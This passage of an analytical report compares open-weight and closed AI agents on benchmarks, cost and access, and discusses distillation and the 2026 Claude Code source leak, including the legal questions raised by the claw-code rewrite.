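| BrowseComp | hard-to-find facts | 64.6 | 51.5 | 67.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | the same, offline | 69.5 | – | 83.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
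| Mind2Web 2 | answers with citations | 30.7 | 28.0 | 28.0 (Deep Research) |
| WideSearch | collecting many facts | 60.6 | – | 76.2 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | academic questions | 37.2 | 26.6 | 45.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GAIA | multi-step questions | 80.8 | 67.4 | 76.4 (GPT-5) |
| DeepResearch Bench | reports | 48.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| LiveResearchBench | reports | 68.2 | – | 73.1 (GPT-5) |

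QUEST beat Deep Research on all five benchmarks where both have scores, but some of these leads are hard to interpret. On GAIA, QUEST's score covers only the 103 text questions, while Deep Research's covers all 165, including those with images and other files. On BrowseComp, QUEST scored 64.6% with a harness setting that discards the agent's history when the prompt fills up. With QUEST's own method, which sorts earlier findings into trusted, untrusted and uncertain claims, it scored 45.5%, below Deep Research.

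QUEST leads by only 2.7 points on Mind2Web 2 and 1.2 points on DeepResearch Bench. Its developers also took the idea of rubric trees from Mind2Web 2 and borrowed DeepResearch Bench's four criteria for reports. QUEST may therefore score well on these two benchmarks partly because it was trained for their style of grading, and it might help less with other kinds of request.

Claude Opus 4.5 beat QUEST by 2.4 to 15.6 points on all five benchmarks that report scores for both. The closed systems in the table all date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. QUEST-35B is therefore a credible open replacement for the original Deep Research, but not for the best closed research agents of late 2026.

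### Closed parts inside open agents

A downloadable model may need closed services to work as its developers intended. When it runs, QUEST uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to summarise the web pages it visits and to condense its history. It also uses two commercial services, Serper for Google searches and Jina for fetching pages.

MiroFlow's standard tools include OpenAI's o3 for reasoning, Claude for images, Gemini 2.5 Pro for video and GPT-4o for transcribing speech. When Su and colleagues replaced the image, reasoning and audio tools with open-weight models, the GAIA score fell only from 71.9% to 70.3%. Developers can evidently replace closed models in supporting roles with little loss in performance, but this test still used GPT-5 as the main model.

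*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* compares five open research agents. OWL and OAgents depended on closed models and on paid tools such as Chunkr's document processor and Jina's page reader. The comparison lists Tencent's agent and Alibaba's WebDancer and WebSailor as needing neither, but it doesn't count Google's search service, which charges for use, as a paid tool. Tencent's researchers considered some search service unavoidable and suggested DuckDuckGo as a free option. Tencent's best result with its open model still used GPT-4.1 in supporting roles.

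### Published scores that others could not reproduce

Su and colleagues reran two open frameworks on GAIA and got much lower averages than the developers had published. OWL fell from 69.7% to 53.9%, and AgentOrchestra, in which a main agent directs several specialised ones, fell from 82.4% to 54.6%.

The team had fixed bugs and retried failed connections, and it cautioned that its lower scores do not prove the original claims false. It also develops a competing framework. But Tencent's rerun of OWL also scored lower than the published result, 60.6% compared with 69.1%. Tencent's researchers had left out a paid transcription tool and used a different network, either of which could have lowered the score.

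AgentOrchestra lost about a third of its correct answers at each of GAIA's three levels. Weaker reasoning should have hurt it most on the hardest questions, so a broken tool or a missing setting is a more likely cause. Su and colleagues describe failures of this kind in their own agent. In one run, it found a copy of a scientific paper with only 28 references, but the question required number 29. In another, blocked websites kept it from viewing an image, so it answered 1834, based on a text description, when the correct answer was 1927.

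Published scores can also combine several attempts. MiroFlow using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.1% with a single agent and 82.4% when it merged several agents' answers. Someone who installs an open agent should therefore expect a lower score than the published one, at least until they have the same paid tools and settings.

### Why a trained model may fail in another harness

In their October 2026 study of harnesses, Liu and Han mention that models trained on runs from one harness have lost as much as 29 points in another. The figure comes from *DCAS*, in which Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested four trained coding models and the two general models they were built from. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved.

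| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before agent training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, before agent training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Nebius lost 29 points when moved from OpenHands, where its developers had recorded its training runs, to mini-SWE-agent. Other models in the table lost more. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, which could not parse the format of its tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. Nex-N1 lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent, even though its developers had trained it on runs in several formats.

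Thangarajah and colleagues used published OpenHands scores for the four trained models and Qwen3-30B, and measured all the other scores themselves. Published scores often cannot be reproduced, so this could exaggerate the losses. It cannot explain them all, because Nebius also scored 26 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, and the team measured both of those scores.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences to training, because the two general models varied by fewer points. But Qwen3-32B lost proportionally more than Nebius did, keeping only about a quarter of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent. Some of the drop is probably because that minimal harness is hard for models of this size. The agent-trained models also did better than their starting models in 15 of the 16 combinations, and only SWE-Lego in OpenCode did worse. Moving to an unfamiliar harness usually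 reduced the benefit of training without eliminating it.

The team suggests this happens because models learn different planning habits in each harness, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. In one experiment in Claude Code, a Qwen coding model with about 30 billion parameters solved 42.8% of the tasks on its own and 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 first wrote it a plan. This shows that plans can help a lot, but it is weaker evidence that planning habits cause the losses between harnesses. Claude could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing the plan, so it may have found the bug for the smaller model.

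Thangarajah and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on 576 successful runs in Claude Code, with GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, as the teacher. Without a separate planning step, its score rose by 10 points in Claude Code, but by only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, two harnesses it had not been trained in.

Training a small model for one harness can also weaken its more general abilities. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write a missing function in Django. After a seven-billion-parameter model was trained for the harness SWE-agent, its score inside the harness rose from zero to 24.5%, but its score outside fell from 52.9% to 5.9%. The 32-billion-parameter version improved slightly outside the harness after training, so the damage is not inevitable.

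Peng and colleagues had better results with a personal-assistant model. It solved 59.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts in a simple harness, and 73.9% after they moved it to ZeroClaw, a stronger one. The share it solved in all three attempts rose from 31.7% to 41.0%.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers often express the gap in months, by finding when the leading closed models had the ability that the best open-weight model has now. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at four months for January to May 2026. That estimate uses an index of many benchmarks, so it doesn't measure agents specifically.

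Most estimates of the lag are higher for tasks that need an agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading models overall. CAISI ran every model in the same harness with the same token limit. On PortBench, a non-public test in which agents rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their scores on the public SWE-bench Verified were much closer, at 74%, 79% and 81% respectively.

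DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 matched models about two months old, but on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a smaller gap on public benchmarks (four to six months) than on private ones (eight to ten). Developers can prepare for public tests or accidentally train on leaked answers, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models will do on unfamiliar work.

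A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. CAISI rates models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Several governments have tested models on hacking, which requires long chains of actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the gap was wider on simulated attacks with many steps than on narrow tasks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

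Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. The release led some observers to think open-weight models had caught up with closed ones, but these results suggest that this depends on the task.

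The gap also grows on harder tasks for a model that a small organisation could host. In Liu and Han's runs with Claude Code, the locally run Qwen3.8-27B trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 17 points on the easier repair tasks and 36 on the hardest. The open-weight model may be good enough for routine repairs.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation's contribution to the quality of Chinese open-weight models is still disputed.

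Agent researchers commonly train models on the output of other models. Tencent's team trained its model on runs by GPT-4.1, and QUEST's developers in the United States used tasks by Claude and summaries by GPT-5-mini. Peng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, recorded 107,000 runs by two Chinese open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The 35-billion-parameter model they trained on these runs reached 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified when a second model chose the best of several attempts. The practice is common, but that doesn't mean the providers of closed models permit it.

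The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled" and expects it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. A model trained to imitate another model's answers could well develop uneven skills, since it practises only what those answers contain. But uneven scores are weak evidence of distillation, because they could also result from Moonshot putting more of its own training into web design than into hacking.

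Distilled data from 576 runs raised a model's score by 10 points in Thangarajah and colleagues' experiment, so even modest use of a closed model might matter for a particular skill. This result does not show that a few hundred runs could produce a model as broadly capable as Kimi K3.

Peng and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to use web browsers, starting with about 400 recorded runs, and after reinforcement learning it outperformed its 235-billion-parameter teacher. A company could therefore distil a closed model and still owe much of its success to its own training. Separating the two contributions would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which outsiders cannot do for Kimi K3. If open-weight models depend heavily on distillation, providers could widen the gap by restricting access to their models. Such restrictions would be much less effective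 against developers with their own tasks and practice environments.

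## Is it lawful to rebuild a closed agent?

In the European Union and the United States, developers may generally write a new program that does what a closed one does, because copyright protects code but not function. They run a greater legal risk if they work from the original's source code, break a contract to study the product, or choose a name that customers could confuse with it. These limits began to matter in practice in spring 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code and a developer released a rewrite within hours.

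### How Claude Code's source became public

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where developers download software. Customers normally receive a compiled version that is hard to read. On 31 March 2026, version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that connects the compiled program to the original code. According to Trend Micro, the tool that builds Claude Code creates this file by default, and Anthropic's list of files to exclude from the package did not cover it.

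The security researcher Chaofan Shou soon noticed the file. It pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Scientific American puts the total at roughly 512,000 lines. An Anthropic spokesperson blamed human error in packaging and said that no sensitive customer data had leaked. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the team had made a mistake in a manual step of its release process, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports.

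The leak exposed the harness but not the Claude models. Outsiders had already worked out parts of the harness, but the leaked source also showed how Claude Code assembles its prompts and included unreleased features, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code, according to Fortune (2026). A developer extracted code from the official package and used it to make OpenAGI, which offered the same features without Anthropic's login. In a takedown notice that March, Anthropic (2025) quoted the project's own description of where its code came from, and GitHub applied the notice to 15 repositories. The case was straightforward because the developer openly said he had taken the code.

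### Why GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories

Anthropic used the same procedure in 2026. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets a copyright holder notify a website that a user has posted infringing material. A website that promptly removes the material is protected from liability for it, so it has a strong reason to comply even though no judge has reviewed the claim.

By then, thousands of people had made forks, which are personal copies of a repository that stay linked to the original. When GitHub removes the original, it does not automatically disable the forks unless the notice explicitly includes them, a policy it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). Anthropic claimed in its notice that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub disabled the whole network of over 8,100 repositories.

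Some takedown notices went to developers who had copied nothing from the leak and had only forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. One, known as Theo, had only edited a skill. Cherny wrote that this "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. The company then reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to a PCMag report reposted by APH Networks as *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

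The figure of 8,100 given for Anthropic's takedown requests counts repositories, though some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, describe it as the number of separate requests. A single notice can affect many repositories. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), an analysis for the intellectual-property blog IPKat, reports that GitHub processed 2,661 notices affecting 47,288 repositories in 2025. That is an average of about 18 repositories per notice.

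### Claw-code, the overnight rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and heavy user of Claude Code, published a rewrite of it called claw-code while copies of the leaked code were still spreading. His account is in the project's introduction, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026). He woke at 4 a.m. on 31 March to a flood of messages about the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might sue him just for having the code on his machine. He then used OpenAI's Codex, with an add-on that coordinates several agents, to rewrite the core features in Python, and published the result before sunrise.

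The first version was much less complete than its fame suggests. The introduction describes commands that summarize the project and list its tools, but none that gives the agent a programming task. It also states that the Python code could not yet replace the original. The project still reports gaining 50,000 stars in two hours.

Development later moved from Python to Rust, and ultraworkers' *Claw Code* describes the Python code as a reference copy. In June, ghtrends (2026) listed 193,624 stars for claw-code and 131,730 for Anthropic's repository. It also noted that claw-code's introduction warns readers not to treat it as a serious production project.

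### What copyright protects in software

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but leaves others free to use the idea. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. The Congressional Research Service traces this rule to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1880 case in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about an accounting system did not cover the system itself.

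#### SAS Institute v World Programming

The leading European ruling on software functions is *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SAS Institute sold statistical software whose users wrote programs in SAS's own language. World Programming (WPL) wrote a competing product that could run those programs and tried to make it produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Its engineers had bought copies of a learning edition and studied how it behaved, without seeing the source code.

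The court held that a program's functionality, its programming language and the format of its data files are not forms of expression of the program, so the EU directive on software copyright does not protect them. It reasoned that protecting them would let a company monopolise ideas and hold back technical progress. It left open whether general copyright law might protect the language and the file formats as works.

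The court also held that a customer with a licensed copy may observe, study and test the program to discover its underlying ideas while running it or doing anything else the licence allows. The licence cannot remove this right. World Programming's licence permitted only non-production use, but SAS Institute could not rely on that limit to stop its rival from learning how the program worked.

Two parts of the judgment favour the original developer. Copying from the user manual can infringe if it reproduces the manual's particular choice, sequence and combination of words. A competitor who obtained the source code for the language or file formats and used it to write similar elements could also be found to have partially reproduced the program. Copying a program's functions is therefore much safer for developers who have never had its code.

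#### Google v. Oracle

The US Supreme Court case *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021) was about code that Google copied when it built Android. Google wanted the millions of programmers who knew Java to be able to use familiar commands, so it copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code from Java SE. These lines name the available tasks and sort them into groups, which lets a command such as `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)` find the right program. Google wrote its own implementing code, which carries out the tasks.

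The court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covers declaring code, without deciding the question, and held that Google's copying was fair use. This US doctrine permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The court found that all four favoured Google.

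The ruling helps developers who need to reuse an interface that programmers already know. It gives less support to those who copy the rest of a program, because the court placed implementing code closer to the core of copyright and stressed that Google had written its own implementing code.

### Is claw-code a clean-room rewrite?

A clean-room rewrite separates the people who study the original code from those who write the new program. If the new program resembles the old one, its writers can show that the resemblance did not come from copying. Jenkins cites the US case *Computer Associates v. Altai* in connection with this physical separation of developers.

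Jin calls claw-code a clean-room rewrite, but his own account contradicts this. He writes that he originally studied the exposed code to understand its harness, tools and workflow. He describes one continuous session that ran from reading the original's structure to producing tested Python code. In his introduction, he doesn't mention giving a written description to a second team, and Codex apparently worked on both stages. The leaked files were also in the repository for a time before he removed them.

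The project also included a "parity audit" command, which compares the rewrite with a local archive of the original if the user has one. It is normal to test a rewrite by comparing its behaviour with the original's, but comparing its code with leaked source gives the developers continuing access to the material that a clean room is meant to keep from them.

The replication project OccupySaaS is stricter, with written rules that bar decompiled code and confidential material. OpenAGI would have broken the rule on code, and claw-code's use of leaked source conflicts with the purpose of both rules. Such rules don't prove that every contributor followed them, but they give a project a standard for checking and rejecting contributions.

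Developers could use AI to set up something closer to a clean room. One agent would read the original and write a description of its functions, a person would remove any copied code, and a second agent with no access to the source would write the program. But the second agent's model might have been trained on the source, especially once thousands of copies had circulated on GitHub. Jenkins notes that courts had not yet applied the test of independent creation to AI.

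Claw-code fails the clean-room standard, but copyright law does not require a clean room, and a developer who has read a program can still write a different one. To find infringement, a court would have to conclude that the rewrite copied protected expression from the original.

### Is a translation into Python a copy?

Claude Code was written in TypeScript and claw-code first appeared in Python, so few lines could match exactly, but that alone does not protect Jin. US copyright owners have the exclusive right to prepare derivative works, which are new works based on existing ones, and EU law gives a program's owner the exclusive right to translate and adapt it. A Python version that followed the TypeScript code step by step could infringe in the same way as an unauthorised French translation of a novel.

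Jin's introduction gives Anthropic some evidence of close copying. It says the port mirrors the original's top-level files, subsystem names, and lists of commands and tools. The project's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, also says claw-code mirrors the architecture of the TypeScript version. In the Google case, a lower court held that copyright can cover the organisation of an interface, and the Supreme Court left that question open.

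In Jin's defence, many of these similarities may be functional. Every coding agent needs tools for reading and editing files, a way to route tool calls and a way to manage sessions. Names such as "tools" and "commands" are too ordinary to show creativity on their own. The first Python version also contained very little working code, so it may have reproduced little of how Claude Code carries out its tasks.

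Jin could also claim fair use. The Supreme Court's opinion cites earlier appeals rulings, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, that allowed developers to copy a whole program as a step towards making a new product. But those developers copied code to reach the functional elements they needed to make compatible products. Jin read the source to build a similar agent. The table compares his position with Google's on the four fair use factors.

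| Factor | Google and Java | Jin and Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | a new platform for smartphones | another coding agent for the same kind of work |
| Nature of the original | code that names and organises tasks | the code and design of a whole harness |
| Amount taken | 11,500 lines, 0.4% of the Java interface's code | unknown without a detailed comparison |
| Market effect | little harm to Java's main market, desktops and laptops | possible loss of Claude Code subscriptions |

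Jin's fair use claim looks weaker than Google's in both the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. But he would not need fair use if a comparison showed that he had taken only ideas and functions. Claw-code's developers say that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. Jenkins considers that claim legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs. A court would also have to examine each version separately, because the Rust code could be closer to or further from the original than the first Python code.

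#### The Copilot ruling

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers complained that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their open-source code without their names or licence terms. They sued under a part of the DMCA that forbids removing such information. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of that claim on 16 September 2026, which may seem to help people who rewrite code with AI.

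The programmers themselves alleged in their complaint that Copilot generates code from statistical patterns. The court concluded that this creates a new work, which never carried the authors' copyright information, so Copilot had not removed any. National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* explains that the result might have been different if Copilot had retrieved stored copies, as a search engine does.

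The judges expressly declined to decide whether AI-generated code infringes copyright, according to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*, so the ruling does not make AI rewrites lawful. The complaint also described a process that drew on patterns learned across millions of projects, whereas Jin's session started from the leaked program itself. Giving a model a file and asking for the same thing in Python is much closer to making a translation.

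In another dispute, the Third Circuit ruled against a defunct research start-up over content from the legal database Westlaw. The court said that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning soon.

### Does AI-written code have copyright at all?

Anthropic may be unable to enforce a copyright in Claude Code, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it and US copyright law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The US Copyright Office refuses protection when an AI system determines the traditional elements of authorship.

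The 90% figure doesn't establish how much of Claude Code is unprotected, because it doesn't measure how closely the engineers directed the work, how much they rewrote, or how they chose and arranged the parts. Human authors could have rights in those contributions even if a model generated most of the lines, and they would certainly have a stronger claim to the code they wrote themselves. In a lawsuit, Anthropic might therefore have to show which passages people created and that Jin took something from them.

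Claw-code has the same weakness, since Codex wrote much of it. Its MIT licence lets people reuse the code on conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. If no human author owns the code, the licence may cover little, and others could ignore its conditions.

That would not protect the project from an infringement claim by Anthropic. Infringement depends on what claw-code took from Claude Code, while its own copyright depends on what people contributed to it. Jenkins links the two by suggesting that claw-code probably lacks originality and is therefore a derivative work. But a purely mechanical translation could have no copyright of its own and still infringe someone else's.

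### Replicas built only from observed behaviour

Most replicas raise fewer copyright problems than claw-code. Hugging Face built Open Deep Research from OpenAI's public description, existing open-source parts and its own code. This is close to what World Programming did. In the EU, a developer who watches a closed agent search the web, read pages and write a report may write another program that does the same.

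Copying an agent's text requires more care than copying its functions. Agents contain long passages of prose, such as system prompts, tool descriptions and character files. The CJEU's treatment of the SAS manual suggests that courts could protect the wording of a long prompt but would not protect the behaviour it produces. A developer can learn from the posted Manus prompt that an agent should save a long report in sections, then write that rule in new words, but copying the whole prompt is riskier. Muse's near-identical version of OpenClaw's SOUL.md differs because an open-source licence allows such copying if the user follows its conditions.

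Hosted agents also differ from the software in the SAS case. European law lets a person who has the right to use a copy of a program observe and test it. Claude Code customers download a copy, but customers of Deep Research or Muse send requests to a program on the company's servers and may never receive one. Rewriting a hosted agent's functions would still not copy any code, but the company might have more freedom to restrict testing by contract.

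### Trade secrets after a leak

Doubts about copyright in AI-written code are leading some companies to rely more on trade secrets. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that they are also documenting their engineers' contributions and keeping people involved in high-value projects. Trade secret law can protect the design of a harness as well as its code, and it does not require a human author.

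The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The act does not treat reverse engineering or independent development as improper. A developer who infers a closed agent's design from lawful use of the product therefore has a good defence, at least under this law.

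Someone who works from a leak has a weaker defense. The act can also cover a person who uses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that they got it by accident or mistake. Jin knew that the code had been exposed, and Anthropic announced the error the same day. His best reply would be that the information was no longer secret, since Anthropic had published it in a public registry and thousands of people had copied it within hours. The similar exposure in 2025 could make it harder for Anthropic to show that its precautions were reasonable.

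This defence would become stronger with time, as more people learned the contents. It would not remove any copyright in the code, which lasts whether or not the code is secret. Developers who read public articles about the leaked design and then write their own code are therefore safer than those who keep the files.

### Contract terms

The terms of closed AI services commonly forbid customers to reverse engineer the services or use them to develop competing products or models. The second restriction is the main contractual obstacle to distillation. A customer can break such terms without copying any code, so a developer whose replica raises no copyright problem may still face a contract claim.

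The dispute between SAS Institute and World Programming shows that the legal outcome can depend on the country. The conduct at issue was much the same in Europe and the United States, where World Programming's engineers had studied SAS Institute's program and written their own version. The European court held that the licence could not prevent a customer from studying the program. In the United States, SAS Institute sued over the same learning edition, and in 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld a judgment of about $79 million against World Programming for breach of the licence and fraud in obtaining it.

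Contracts bind only the people who accept them. A developer who works from public demonstrations and news reports, without opening an account, has not agreed to the provider's terms. But most serious replication involves using the product, and Jin had been one of Claude Code's heaviest users. Anthropic could argue that its terms covered his work, though a court would have to decide whether they applied to source code he obtained through a leak.

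A provider can also close the developer's account without going to court. If the replica runs on that provider's model, this could be a more immediate threat than a lawsuit.

### Names and trademarks

A trademark protects a name that customers use to identify who made a product. It does not cover the product's functions, but it can prevent a replica from using a name that suggests a connection with the original company. OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot, which sounds much like Claude. After Anthropic objected, Steinberger renamed the agent Moltbot in January 2026 and then, within days, OpenClaw, but he could keep its code and features.

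Claw-code's name is also a play on Claude Code. The project states that it has no affiliation with Anthropic and does not own the original source. This disclaimer can reduce confusion, but a court could still reject the name. A later copy of the introduction, *Claw Code*, removes Anthropic's names from Jin's story. It says that the "Claw Code" source had been exposed and that his girlfriend feared legal action from "the original authors".

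## Who can use open-source agents in practice, and who decides?

Anyone may download and run OpenClaw for free, but an open-source licence covers only the code. Using the agent also requires a model, money to pay for it and enough skill to connect it to the agent. Model providers can refuse customers or change their prices, and website owners can block agents. Open-source agents have therefore mainly served people with some technical skill, while far more people have signed up for Meta's Muse, a ready-made product.

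### Prices at launch and later

When OpenAI launched Deep Research, only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan could use it. Gulati tried Hugging Face's replica on one GAIA question the day the replica came out. The run took 2 minutes and 24 seconds, produced the right answer and cost about 6 cents in model fees. At that rate, $200 would cover more than 3,000 such questions. The cost was low partly because he used a small model, o3-mini, and the question had a one-line answer, which needs much less text than a long report.

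The closed products soon became easier to get. OpenAI added Deep Research to its $20 plan later in February 2025, with a monthly cap, and gave free users a lighter version in April. Monica opened Manus to everyone in May.

The newer personal agents vary more in who can use them. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, after offering them to higher tiers in September. Anthropic's Claude Duet, which checks a user's connected accounts every few hours and prepares replies, is still a research preview. According to Business Today, these checks count towards the same usage limits as the subscriber's other work with Claude.

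| Product | Who could use it at launch | Later access |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | subscribers paying $200 a month | $20 plan, then a lighter free version |
| Manus | people with an invitation | anyone |
| Muse | people in the United States, with a free tier | extended to the United Kingdom |
| Dots | OpenAI's higher-paying subscribers | $20 plan |
| Claude Duet | US subscribers to Claude Pro or Max, through a waitlist | – |

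Replicas of Deep Research and Manus appeared before access to the originals widened, but there is little evidence that they caused the change. Two days before Hugging Face published its copy, OpenAI had already said in its launch announcement that subscribers to the $20 plan would get access next. Competition between closed products could also explain lower prices. Google had released a deep research product in December 2024, and Gulati noted that nobody had seriously tried to copy it.

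It is also unclear whether open-source agents led companies to widen access to their personal agents. Muse launched with a free tier weeks before OpenMuse existed, so OpenMuse can't have been the reason for it. OpenClaw might have influenced it, since people could already get a free agent. CopilotKit listed its copy of Dots before OpenAI made Dots available to $20 subscribers, but Fortune presented that move as part of OpenAI's competition with Muse.

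### What it costs to run OpenClaw

In the Harness-Bench tests by Yao and colleagues, a task run with OpenClaw cost $0.153 on average, which gives a rough estimate of $92 for 20 tasks a day over 30 days. The average covers eight models at their providers' official API prices, and five of the eight also did the tasks with images. It excludes two models that ran locally, as well as the cost of the user's computer and electricity.

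A user normally pays for one model, and OpenClaw's performance can differ greatly from the eight-model average depending on which one they choose. The table shows OpenClaw's score on the 274 general tasks and the share it completed in full.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Full credit | Cost of 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 | 31.0% | $192 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.3 | 28.8% | $188 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.4 | 26.6% | $124 |
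| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.3 | 27.0% | $108 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 | 26.6% | $58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.8 | 28.5% | $12 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.0 | 28.5% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.8 | 26.3% | $6 |
| Gemma-4-31B (local) | 58.8 | 23.4% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B (local) | 58.3 | 26.3% | – |

The most expensive model cost 31 times as much as the cheapest and scored about 5 points higher. Running 600 tasks on any of the three cheapest models cost less than a $20 subscription. Chance may explain small differences in score, but the differences in cost are too large for that.

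Because OpenClaw completed only 27% of tasks in full, each fully completed task cost about $0.56 on average. Users would also have to find and fix whatever the agent left undone.

Other estimates are much higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the cost at $0.50 to $2.00 per task with Claude, or $300 to $1,200 for 600 tasks. It also says an OpenClaw agent running all day costs $1,000 to $5,000 in API fees. At Harness-Bench's average, $1,000 would pay for about 6,500 tasks, or one every 13 seconds, so the daily figure describes either extreme use or much more expensive tasks. Still, a personal agent that keeps checking an inbox uses tokens even when it finds nothing to do, and a benchmark of separate tasks doesn't measure that use.

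A $20 subscription to a closed agent makes the bill predictable and usually includes the server the agent runs on, but it may not include the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the Max and Ultra plans include Fable models, while Pro subscribers pay for them by use. API customers pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, compared with $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5.

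### The cost of running a model at home

People can avoid API fees by running an open-weight model on their own computer, but this requires a lot of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes if each parameter uses two bytes. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The computer also needs memory for the prompt.

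Xataka reports that rising hardware prices have made it difficult for many people to run a local model. If a suitable computer costs $2,000, then ignoring electricity, it would pay for itself in about 22 months if it replaced $92 a month in API fees, but would take more than 20 years if it replaced GLM-5.3-Flash at $8 a month. GLM-5.3-Flash also scored about 10 points higher than either local model in Yao and colleagues' test.

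Saving money is therefore a weak reason to buy a computer to run an agent, unless the agent will get very heavy use. Privacy and independence from a provider are better reasons.

### How hard the setup is

Setting up an open-source agent has often required technical skill. When Gulati installed Open Deep Research, its list of required software left out the library it was built on, and he had to find an unreleased version of that library. He also needed accounts and keys from three companies.

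OpenClaw was easier to install, but still called for some experience. Before version 2.0, Codecademy told readers of its tutorial to be comfortable with the terminal (a window for typed commands) and to have Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript code) already installed. One command then installed the agent, and the user answered a series of setup questions.

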